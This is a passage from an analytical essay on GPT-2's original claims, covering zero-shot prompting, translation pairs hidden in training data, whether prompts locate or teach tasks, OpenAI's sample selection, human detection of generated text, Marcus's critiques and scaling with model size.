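The GPT-2 prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, which weakens the claim that the model did these tasks without examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called the term "zero-shot" ambiguous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, because a method that puts demonstrations in the prompt is "not truly learning from zero examples". They kept "zero-shot" for prompts with only an instruction, and used "one-shot" for prompts with a single demonstration and "few-shot" for prompts with more, typically 10 to 100.

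Their results for GPT-3 show how much the distinction can matter.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Winograd schemas | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

Brown and colleagues found that examples helped GPT-3 most with factual questions and translation, the same tasks for which GPT-2 was given examples. GPT-2 would probably have scored lower on these tasks with an instruction alone. It is hard to say how much lower, because they also found that the benefit of examples often grows with model size, and GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

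CoQA is a borderline case. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the earlier part of each conversation, including the correct answers to previous questions. The test is designed that way, and a system needs the history to understand the next question. But the history also shows the model the expected length and form of an answer, much as worked examples would.

Defenders of the original claim can reply that a few examples in a prompt are very different from a training set, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and the same GPT-2 can both translate and answer questions. The claim that GPT-2 did these tasks without task-specific training therefore holds. But the paper does not show that GPT-2 could do all of them from a bare instruction, and "TL;DR:" is the only task cue in it that comes close to one.

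GPT-3 later scored far higher than GPT-2 on every task in the table, which also shows that GPT-2's poor results did not reflect a limit of the method. Size is not the only reason for the improvement. OpenAI had stopped filtering out non-English text, which made up 7% of GPT-3's training data by word count, so the translation scores also reflect training on much more French.

### Natural demonstrations as hidden supervision

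A model trained on web pages that contain translations has been given examples of translation, even if nobody planned it. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that could translate without being deliberately trained to. They used software to find passages that contained two languages and then to match sentences that were translations of each other. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translated pair, but PaLM's training text was so large that this came to more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. An ordinary French-to-English translation system trained on these pairs did nearly as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

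Researchers usually request a translation from a language model by writing "French:" before the place where the French should go. The searches also found that this was one of the most common labels next to translations in PaLM's training text. When Briakou and colleagues replaced English language names with native ones found in the data, such as "Français:", PaLM's zero-shot translation out of English improved markedly, largely because its output was more often in the right language. A prompt that looks like an instruction may work because it resembles the opening of a translation on a web page.

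To find out whether PaLM's ability depended on the pairs, the team trained smaller models with and without them. They replaced the training examples that contained translations, about 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the average zero-shot score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. With 8 billion parameters, it fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could evidently learn more from weaker clues, though the filter may have missed some translations.

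In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing all documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations raised it to 20.2, while putting back only the far larger group that switched between languages without translating raised it to just 12.4.

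GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is close in size to the models that depended most on translated text. The French in its training data was also scarce and mostly in fragments, some with an English translation alongside. It therefore seems likely that GPT-2 owed much of its translation ability to translations that happened to be in its training data. The evidence is indirect, because the later models were trained on far more foreign text and nobody in these studies retrained GPT-2 itself.

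The finding fits Radford and colleagues' original hypothesis that GPT-2 learns tasks from natural demonstrations. It counts against the more ambitious reading that GPT-2's ability to translate came from a general understanding of language. If GPT-2 learns tasks from examples on web pages, its success at translation is no reason to expect success at tasks that seldom appear there.

Still, learning from translation examples hidden in the training data does not rule out general ability. The examples were unlabelled and scattered among millions of unrelated pages, and the test sentences were generally different from them. Shao and colleagues also found that removing mixed-language documents hardly affected scores on tests of understanding and reasoning, and reduced scores for answering questions across languages by 10% on average. Translation may be unusually dependent on direct demonstrations.

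### Locating a task or learning it

A prompt could help a model by teaching it something new, which researchers call task learning, or by indicating which of the things it has already learned is wanted now, which they call task location or task recognition. Somebody who reads "4 + 5 = 9, 2 + 6 = 8, 3 + 4 =" and writes 7 has located addition, having learned it years before. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks or locating them.

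In 2020 nostalgebraist used OpenAI's arithmetic tests of GPT-3 to argue that learning a task from the prompt had been confused with recognising a task the model already knew. OpenAI had given GPT-3 fifty solved problems before each new one. He argued that a model that already knows how to add should not need fifty examples to see that addition is wanted. After forty-nine examples, the fiftieth could rule out only absurd rules, such as ordinary addition in which "52" means 37. If GPT-3 had worked out the rules of arithmetic from the prompt, it would have a general ability to reason about arbitrary formal systems. He thought such an ability would be remarkable, and doubted that GPT-3 had it.

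If the examples in a prompt only help a model identify a task it can already do, scores should rise quickly with the first few examples and then level off. Suppose a model initially gives addition and one rival task equal probability, and each example is ten times as likely under addition. The odds in favour of addition are then 100 to 1 after two examples and 100,000 to 1 after five. A real model might identify the task less efficiently, so a slow rise would not prove that it is learning the task from the examples.

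*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 worked examples, with either correct answers or random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores were mostly only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random answers than with correct ones, and still much higher than without examples. A model that was learning the task from the examples should have done much worse with random answers. Scores also improved little beyond about eight examples.

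Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences reduced several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the possible answers with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the answer from the input. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the text is laid out. The model must already connect kind words with favourable reviews.

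This evidence is weaker for GPT-2 than it looks. When the researchers used the model in the ordinary way, predicting the answer from the question, it did no better than guessing on many of the datasets, so wrong labels could hardly have made it worse on those. There are also exceptions to the overall result. On one set of financial sentences, random labels lowered another model's score by nearly 14 points, and in later work that Min and colleagues cite, reversed labels did substantially more harm than random ones.

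Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the main reply to the location view. They kept the condition with random labels, in which a model can rely only on recognition, and added one in which recognition should not help. In the new condition, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. A model could succeed only by learning from the examples which symbol stood for which label.

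Across 16 datasets and three families of models, scores with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples, and even models with 350 million parameters beat guessing. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they were given, while large models improved steadily up to the 32 examples tested. The largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. Both accounts are therefore right about some models, since small ones mostly recognise tasks and large ones can also learn something from the prompt.

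However, the models learned only a little in this experiment. A model that can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to learn that favourable ones are now labelled 1. Pan and colleagues conceded that this might be an advanced form of recognition.

GPT-2 falls at the small end of their range, where they found recognition and little else. Its own results fit this, since "TL;DR:" is too short to teach a model how to summarise, and whatever ability it called up must have come from WebText. This is consistent with the paper's mechanism, because the model still acquired the ability without a labelled dataset. But it limits the sense in which GPT-2 was "general". A prompt could select from a collection of partly learned tasks, but there is no good evidence that it could add a new one.

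### Later evidence on learning from prompts

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked models' abilities to recognise a task and to learn one from examples during training, and found that the two compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at using examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for internal vectors that could transfer a task from a prompt to another copy of the model. They could detect the general type of task throughout the prompt, but found vectors that enabled the other copy to do the task only at certain tokens. These vectors became more effective as the prompt supplied more examples, so the model was using the later examples too, not merely matching the first one to a stored task.

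A language model can take in information from a prompt without being able to use it well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports experiments in which prompts defined new meanings. Models with openly available weights often encoded these meanings internally but had trouble using them, even to predict the next token.

A harder test is to put knowledge in the prompt that a model could not have learned in training. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts, with material such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or altered scientific definitions, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the context, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Learning from a prompt was therefore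 still difficult for the models of early 2026, though stronger models have appeared since. The gap between 1% and 23.7% matters more for the dispute over whether prompts only locate tasks learned in training, because a model can't learn an invented country's laws by recognising a familiar task.

How far a model relies on its prompt also depends on its training, because a model learns to store less when the answer is usually in the text it is given. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models on the same books but varied how much text they could see at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on questions without supporting documents peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell. The researchers also fine-tuned larger models on exam questions accompanied by eight documents. When more of those documents were relevant, the models later made better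 use of helpful documents, but they did worse without any and were more easily thrown off by misleading ones.

It is risky to infer GPT-2's abilities from those of its successors. A recent model that learns the laws of an invented country from its prompt differs from GPT-2 in size, in the length of text it trained on and in much else. Its success shows that a language model can learn a new task from a prompt, which was still a conjecture in 2019, but not that GPT-2 had begun to do so.

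## Realistic text as evidence of ability

GPT-2 became famous far more for its prose than for its scores on translation or summarisation. OpenAI also claimed a jump in the realism and coherence of generated text, and its announcement offered eight samples as evidence.

### How OpenAI chose the samples

OpenAI labelled each sample with the number of tries behind it.

| Subject of the prompt | Tries |
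|---|---|
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| Theft of nuclear material from a train | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs | 1 |
| Causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| Speech by John F. Kennedy, revived as a robot | 25 |
| Rant against recycling | 25 |

That makes 70 tries for eight texts. The pop star and *The Lord of the Rings* texts took only one or two tries each, which fits OpenAI's estimate that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. The labels don't show whether the staff stopped at the first good continuation or generated a batch and picked the best.

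In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that it had chosen the samples by hand. It called this "some meta-cherry-picking" but believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative". Readers can allow for the discarded tries, whose number OpenAI reported, but not for discarded prompts, because it did not say how many its staff had tried. In May 2019 the company released about 250,000 outputs for each model and sampling setting, which let other researchers study GPT-2's typical output as well as its best.

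Choosing from ten samples raises the chance of getting a text with any given quality by at most a factor of ten. A program that wrote a coherent news story once in a million attempts would almost never produce one in ten tries. So unless OpenAI's staff tried a great many prompts, GPT-2 must have written text like the unicorn story fairly often, though perhaps not most of the time.

Journalists also selected from GPT-2's outputs, and less openly. The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019. Marcus pointed out in The Gradient that for every answer the magazine printed, there were four others that were less coherent or less funny.

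### Coherence and contradiction in the unicorn story

GPT-2's nine-paragraph continuation of the unicorn prompt reads like a news report, attributing claims to a source and alternating quotation with summary. It introduces Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, which is a plausible affiliation for someone exploring the Andes, and still quotes him at the end.

However, the story contradicts itself. The scientist names the unicorns after "their distinctive horn", but in the next sentence they have four horns. The prompt reports a new discovery, but the second paragraph says that the mystery is solved after almost two centuries. The explorers can see the herd from the air and are also close enough to touch the animals' horns. The unicorns speak perfect English in the prompt, "fairly regular" English a few paragraphs later, and then something like a dialect. They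 may have come into being when a human met a unicorn, which would require a unicorn to exist already. Or they may descend from a lost race of people, which becomes an alien race in the last paragraph.

The prose is nearly faultless when read one sentence at a time. Readers will notice most of the contradictions only if they compare sentences or try to picture the scene. "Four-horned unicorns" is an exception because the phrase contradicts itself.

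The other samples have the same weakness. Gimli is "in the thick of the battle" but has not taken part in it. The nuclear material disappears from a train in the prompt and from a university research site in the continuation. The Civil War essay credits Thomas Jefferson with a remark that John Adams made, so at least one of its better sentences was not original. OpenAI itself reported repetition, sudden changes of subject and failures of "world modeling", such as fires burning under water.

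GPT-2 was therefore good at keeping to a subject, a cast of characters and a style, but much worse at keeping track of a situation. The samples support OpenAI's claim about realism better than its claim about coherence, unless coherence means only staying on subject.

### How sampling changes the text

The quality of generated text also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always takes the most probable one, the text tends to repeat itself. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities (untruncated sampling), thousands of unsuitable tokens with tiny individual probabilities can together have a substantial chance of being picked. If the chance of picking a really odd token were 2% at each step, the chance of writing 300 tokens without one would be 0.98 to the power 300, or about 0.2%. Each odd token also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue.

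Three common methods reduce this risk. Suppose the three likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and 2,000 others share the remaining 0.2 equally. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 3, they become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the likeliest tokens up to a total probability of p. With p = 0.7, it keeps two tokens here, but it would keep hundreds where many continuations are reasonable. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the top three become 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, and the combined probability of the other 2,000 falls from 0.2 to less than 0.0001.

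OpenAI generated its published GPT-2 samples with top-k sampling, a fairly recent way of choosing tokens that Fan and colleagues had described in 2018. Some of the apparent gain over earlier systems may have come from the sampling rather than the new model.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, measured how much the generation method affects detection. They generated text with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in three ways and mixed it with real web pages. They then asked university students and a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task to identify the machine-written excerpts, with guessing expected to be right half the time.

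| Sampling method | Students correct | Fine-tuned BERT correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the software. People notice strange words and contradictions, and top-k sampling removes many of the strange words. It also makes common words too common, which a classifier detects but readers don't notice. At the start of a text, 500 tokens made up about 80% of what top-k sampling produced, while at least 1,100 made up the same share of human writing.

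The students judged only 50 excerpts from each method, so the difference between 77% and 71% means little, and Ippolito and colleagues treated nucleus and untruncated samples as equally hard for people to detect. A detector trained on top-k text did worse than guessing on untruncated text. Training on text from a range of sampling methods made detection more reliable, and OpenAI later built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output.

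GPT-2's text therefore seemed realistic to people, although it was not statistically close to human writing. OpenAI's demonstration used the method that made this difference hardest for readers to notice.

### How well readers recognised GPT-2's text

Researchers at Cornell University surveyed readers for OpenAI's study of the staged release. Solaiman and colleagues report that about 200 people per model rated the credibility of generated text on a scale up to 10.

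| Model | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each model is roughly twice the size of the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be 0.2, so chance could easily explain the second gain but not the first. OpenAI called the second increase marginal and said this made it more inclined to release the largest model.

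The survey does not support the idea of a sudden improvement at 1.5 billion parameters. It also measured credibility, which differs slightly from realism because a reader can believe a false story or doubt a true one. OpenAI's summary gives no score for a human-written article on the same scale, so the figures do not show how close GPT-2's text came to human writing in credibility.

A more direct test is to ask readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Ippolito and colleagues first tried this with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Even on the longest excerpts, 192 tokens, the workers were right only about half the time. The researchers took the students through ten examples as a group before testing them. The students were right 71.4% of the time overall, and the best of them scored 85% or more. Two randomly chosen raters agreed on only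 59% of excerpts.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and with GPT-3. It recruited 780 people on the same marketplace and gave each five stories, news articles or recipes of at least 100 words. Readers correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. A reader who recognised 16% of the texts with certainty and guessed the rest would be right about 58% of the time. With GPT-2, readers were most accurate on stories, at 62%, and their accuracy on recipes was statistically no different from guessing.

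Untrained readers thus did slightly better against the largest GPT-2 than they had against a smaller version in the earlier experiment. The human texts may explain this, since Ippolito and colleagues used raw web pages, and their students often mistook a page for machine writing because its formatting was broken. Clark and colleagues used tidier texts. They also put three example texts in each prompt, which is not how people usually ran GPT-2. The percentage of readers fooled therefore depends on the human texts, the prompts and the readers as well as the model.

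Clark and colleagues also asked the readers to explain their ratings and analysed 150 of the replies about GPT-3. Of the labels the researchers gave these replies, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and only 25% concerned meaning. Readers disagreed about whether the same feature, such as a spelling mistake, proved that the author was a human or a machine. The most successful of three short training exercises raised readers' accuracy at telling GPT-3's text from human text to only 55%. Most of these readers were looking for clumsy language, where language models had improved most, and many paid little attention to whether the text made sense.

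These studies show that by 2019 casual readers often could not tell GPT-2's text from a person's, although prepared readers usually could. They don't measure the jump that OpenAI claimed, because none of them included text from the first GPT.

### Realism in later models

Readers have since lost most of that advantage, even in conversation. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute versions with students and paid online participants. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. The final version of the study, *Large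 language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 15-minute conversations, in which interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time.

These results depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 only that it was in a Turing test and should pass for human, its rate fell to 36%. With the same minimal instructions, GPT-4o's rate was 21%, no better than the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short script of rules. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

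Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games. They preferred small talk and questions about feelings, and most often based their verdicts on the style of the language. A lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that a witness was a real person. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, but the two did equally well on the test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

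Work from the second half of 2026 reports similar results. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation and image captions, using 1,916 human judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots were also poor judges, with seven of them identifying only three AI participants across 98 tests.

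Readers' opinions of a text also depend on who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. The same seems to hold for fiction. The Russian news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,682 participants rated AI stories as better and more engaging than human ones, especially when they wrongly thought a person had written them.

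### From fluent text to understanding

Experience with human writers is a poor guide to what GPT-2's text shows about its ability. A person who writes several coherent paragraphs about a subject normally understands something about it, and readers easily assume the same of a program. But people learn language along with everything else they learn about the world, while GPT-2 had only text, so it might have learned to produce similar prose in a different way.

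Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a better argument than one based on how the samples looked. He told The New Yorker in 2019 that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, that would be equivalent to understanding. The idea is that predicting some words requires working something out. To predict the total on a bill, for example, a model has to add up the items, unless it has seen that bill before.

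Marcus replied that prediction is only part of comprehension, since Shakespeare's audience could understand his comparison of somebody to a summer's day without being able to predict it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a language model only has to give each possible next word the right probability, and a surprising comparison should have a low one. Marcus is more persuasive when he argues that understanding a story means building up a record of who did what, where and when, and that a program can produce likely words without such a record.

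Sutskever's claim is about a perfect predictor, and GPT-2 was not one. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, OpenAI put human perplexity at roughly 1 to 2, well below GPT-2's. So even if perfect prediction amounts to understanding, it does not follow that GPT-2 understood what it wrote.

### Marcus's tests

In his January 2020 essay, Marcus called GPT-2 a "major advance" and wrote that its short samples were often indistinguishable from a native speaker's writing. He also praised it for keeping to a topic, staying with the characters it was given and coping with typing errors. But he argued that it had no idea what it was talking about, and he tried to show this with prompts whose right continuation depends on following the situation described.

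Some of the prompts required counting. When a third trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24. Other prompts required inference. Told that everybody in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, GPT-2 concluded in one try that Peter had not known Susan was a ghost, and in another that he did not love her. Told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it concluded that A is bigger than B, which was already a premise.

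Marcus also varied a question that GPT-2 had answered well. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it gave suitable languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. For five less prominent places, Marcus found that only one answer fitted the pattern:

| Place | Language GPT-2 gave |
|---|---|
| Mykonos | Creole |
| Figueres | Spanish |
| Cleveland | Spanish |
| Trenton | Spanish |
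| Hamburg | English |

In another version, Marcus stated outright that Delphi is in Greece and asked what language a man from there most likely speaks. On different tries, GPT-2 answered Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. It reliably named a language, but only sometimes the right one. On a pilot benchmark he presented in December 2019, GPT-2 was about 20.6% accurate.

Some of these examples are more damaging than others. An American from Cleveland has little reason to write "I speak fluent English" but might well mention Spanish, and a German writing in English might mention English. The line about Susan's ghost is illogical but could appear in a story, and GPT-2 was not told to reason rather than tell a story. Sampling also adds noise, because a wrong answer on one try does not mean that the model gave the right answer a low probability. A fairer test would compare the probabilities of the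 possible answers, as OpenAI did with the Winograd schemas, on which GPT-2 did clearly better than guessing.

The answers about cookies and Delphi still count against the model despite these objections, because those prompts leave little doubt about what should follow. A model that understood the situation well would not give three different languages in three tries. The benchmark figure is harder to interpret because the essay doesn't give the number of questions or the score expected from guessing.

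Marcus attributed the enthusiasm for GPT-2 to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output looks like that of someone who understands. ELIZA, a program from 1966, played a therapist and worked almost entirely by matching keywords. If a user mentioned a wife, it asked about relationships. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and just had a larger database.

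The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust impressions, and the Turing test results show that it still occurs. But the effect can't establish that a program understands nothing, because people would be impressed whether or not it understood. The comparison with ELIZA also goes too far, because a keyword script could not have matched GPT-2's results on CoQA or the Winograd schemas.

### Replies to Marcus

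At about the same time, the blogger nostalgebraist thought that Marcus had missed the most interesting thing about GPT-2. In the early 2000s, when he first read about the psychology of language, researchers struggled to build networks that could form the English past tense. GPT-2 handled agreement, irregular verbs and long nested sentences, and it could imitate many styles. After he fine-tuned it on Vladimir Nabokov's novels, it produced passages that he thought would have been good even for Nabokov.

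He admitted that GPT-2 gave mixed results on the "wug test", which psychologists use to see whether children can apply grammatical rules to invented words. He thought this made the model more valuable as evidence, because it showed that a system can write well without some of the abilities that psychologists had thought more basic.

Marcus and nostalgebraist largely agreed on what GPT-2 could do but disagreed on whether fluency without reliable reasoning was an important discovery about language or a distraction from the real problem. If fluency counts as an ability in itself, GPT-2's samples are direct evidence of it, whether or not the model understood what it wrote.

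A year later nostalgebraist withdrew part of the argument. He had presented the transformer as the kind of specially structured network that Marcus had called for in 2001. He now thought he had exaggerated the resemblance, and that the transformer might have no special linguistic properties. He had also come to believe that Marcus would think the approach mistaken however well it performed.

Another reply is that some of the coherence in GPT-2's text came from its readers. The mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin observed in 2019 that GPT-2's samples looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. She suggested that people, too, often read and write without thinking hard, and that GPT-2 could pass for a person in that state. A kinder explanation is that readers correct what they read without noticing. Just as they overlook a repeated "the", they may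 turn a muddled story into a consistent one. Both explanations fit what Clark and colleagues found about readers' attention to form.

Scott Alexander compared the samples to dreams, in which each moment seems to follow from the last although the whole makes no sense. The Middle-earth battle fits this description well. Dreams suggest that a mind can produce vivid, connected material while keeping poor track of the facts, so contradictions alone do not prove that GPT-2 was doing nothing like thinking. But people can usually see that a dream was absurd once they wake up, and nobody had shown that GPT-2 could recognise absurdities in its own text.

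### The same questions for later models

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2022 in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointing out that later models had soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of a cognitive model of the world, had gone away. He thought the newer models had mainly seen more data about how people use words.

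The leading models of 2026 easily answer questions like these. They count the trophies and cookies correctly, know what language people speak in Delphi, and conclude that A is bigger than C. Success on Marcus's own examples proves little by itself, because the examples have been on the web for years and later models may have trained on them. But these models also handle new versions with other objects, names and numbers.

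This counts heavily against the forecast in Marcus's essay. He had called GPT-2 a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, but developers later got reliable answers by building on the same one. However, they supplemented next-token prediction by training later models on people's ratings of answers and on problems with checkable solutions, and by letting the models write out intermediate steps before answering. It is therefore hard to say how strongly these results support Sutskever's original argument.

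Nor do the later successes show that GPT-2 itself had a hidden understanding of plates and cookies that better questions would have brought out.

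## Steady improvement with model size

OpenAI described a qualitative jump in its announcement, but if each increase in model size brings a similar gain, the largest model only continues a trend. A steady trend rules out a break in the curve of scores against size, but GPT-2 could still be a jump past earlier records or past a threshold that matters to users. The trend also strengthens the case that GPT-2 demonstrated a new method, provided that it is regular and continues beyond the sizes OpenAI had tried.

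### The scores by size

Radford and colleagues reported ten measures for each of the four WebText models. The table lists six of them, with the parameter counts as first published.

| Measure | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 87.65% | 92.35% | 93.45% | 93.30% |
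| Children's Book Test, named entities | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.05% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

When each model is compared with the next larger one on the ten measures, the larger model does better in 29 of 30 cases. The exception is a drop of 0.15 points on common nouns, which amounts to one or two questions in a thousand.

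The abstract makes a more specific claim, that performance improves in a "log-linear fashion". If that were exactly true, multiplying the size by ten would always add the same number of points. For two neighbouring models with sizes N_1 and N_2 and scores a_1 and a_2, the gain per tenfold increase is

(a_2 − a_1) / log10(N_2 / N_1).

LAMBADA accuracy rose by 9.49 points from the smallest model to the second, which is 2.95 times as large. The base-10 logarithm of 2.95 is 0.470, so the gain per tenfold increase in size is 9.49/0.470, or 20.2 points.

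| Step | Increase in size | Gain in accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 to 345 million | 2.95 times | 9.49 points | 20.2 points |
| 345 to 762 million | 2.21 times | 4.64 points | 13.5 points |
| 762 to 1,542 million | 2.02 times | 3.12 points | 10.2 points |

The gain halves over the range of model sizes. OpenAI's corrected parameter counts hardly change these figures. Extending a line through the scores of the two middle models gives 64.2% for the largest, a point above its actual score, so GPT-2 fell slightly short of the trend on this test.

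Scores on the Children's Book Test level off sooner. On common nouns, the gain per tenfold increase in model size falls from 10.0 points to 3.2 and then to slightly below zero. Human readers score 96%, so the test had little room left to show whether larger models were still improving.

On WikiText-103, by contrast, there was no overall slowdown. The natural logarithms of the perplexities give losses of 3.62, 3.27, 3.09 and 2.86 per word, from the smallest model to the largest. Per tenfold increase in size, the loss fell by 0.75, then 0.52, then 0.76, so the largest model did a little better than the previous two would suggest. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the rate of improvement held steady for the first two increases in size, then fell by almost three quarters.

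It is therefore fair to call these results "steady", but "log-linear" describes them only loosely. The researchers called their results "much noisier across tasks" than those of Hestness and colleagues, who had studied in 2017 how the performance of several kinds of neural network depends on size and data. The general idea of a scaling trend thus predates GPT-2. OpenAI added evidence that the trend continued past a billion parameters and applied to tasks the model had not been trained on.

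On some of those tasks, the smallest model scored close to zero. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the Natural Questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model, so the smallest model must have scored about 0.8%. It would have done no worse by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Radford and colleagues wrote that on this task and on translation, a model had to be large enough before it could beat trivial methods. This sounds more like a threshold than a log-linear trend, and a dispute about such thresholds began three years later.

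### What four models cannot show

Many curves fit the four LAMBADA accuracies closely. The best straight line, with accuracy plotted against the logarithm of model size, passes within 1.3 percentage points of each. A curve that levels off at 70% fits at least as well. At 175 billion parameters, the line gives an accuracy of 96% and the levelling curve gives just under 70%.

OpenAI also published only one training run for each size, so the table doesn't show how much a score would have changed with different random starting values. This probably matters little for the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss of similar models varies by roughly 0.02 between runs, which shifts perplexity per token by about 2%. Most of the differences in the table are much larger. Scores on particular tasks could vary more, and later experiments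 suggest that some do.

The models also differed in more than size. The researchers tuned each model's learning rate by hand; this rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters. All four models were still improving when training stopped, so their scores partly reflect how fast each one learned. Their shape differed too, with the number of layers growing from 12 to 48. That probably had little effect, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with only 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers when both had about the same total number of parameters.

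### The power law for loss

The 2020 study replaced the four points with a large number of training runs. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They found that when data and training time were not the limiting factor, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10^13.

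L is the average loss per token, and N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. Leaving out the embeddings made the trend much cleaner. They account for about a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 model but only a twentieth in the largest.

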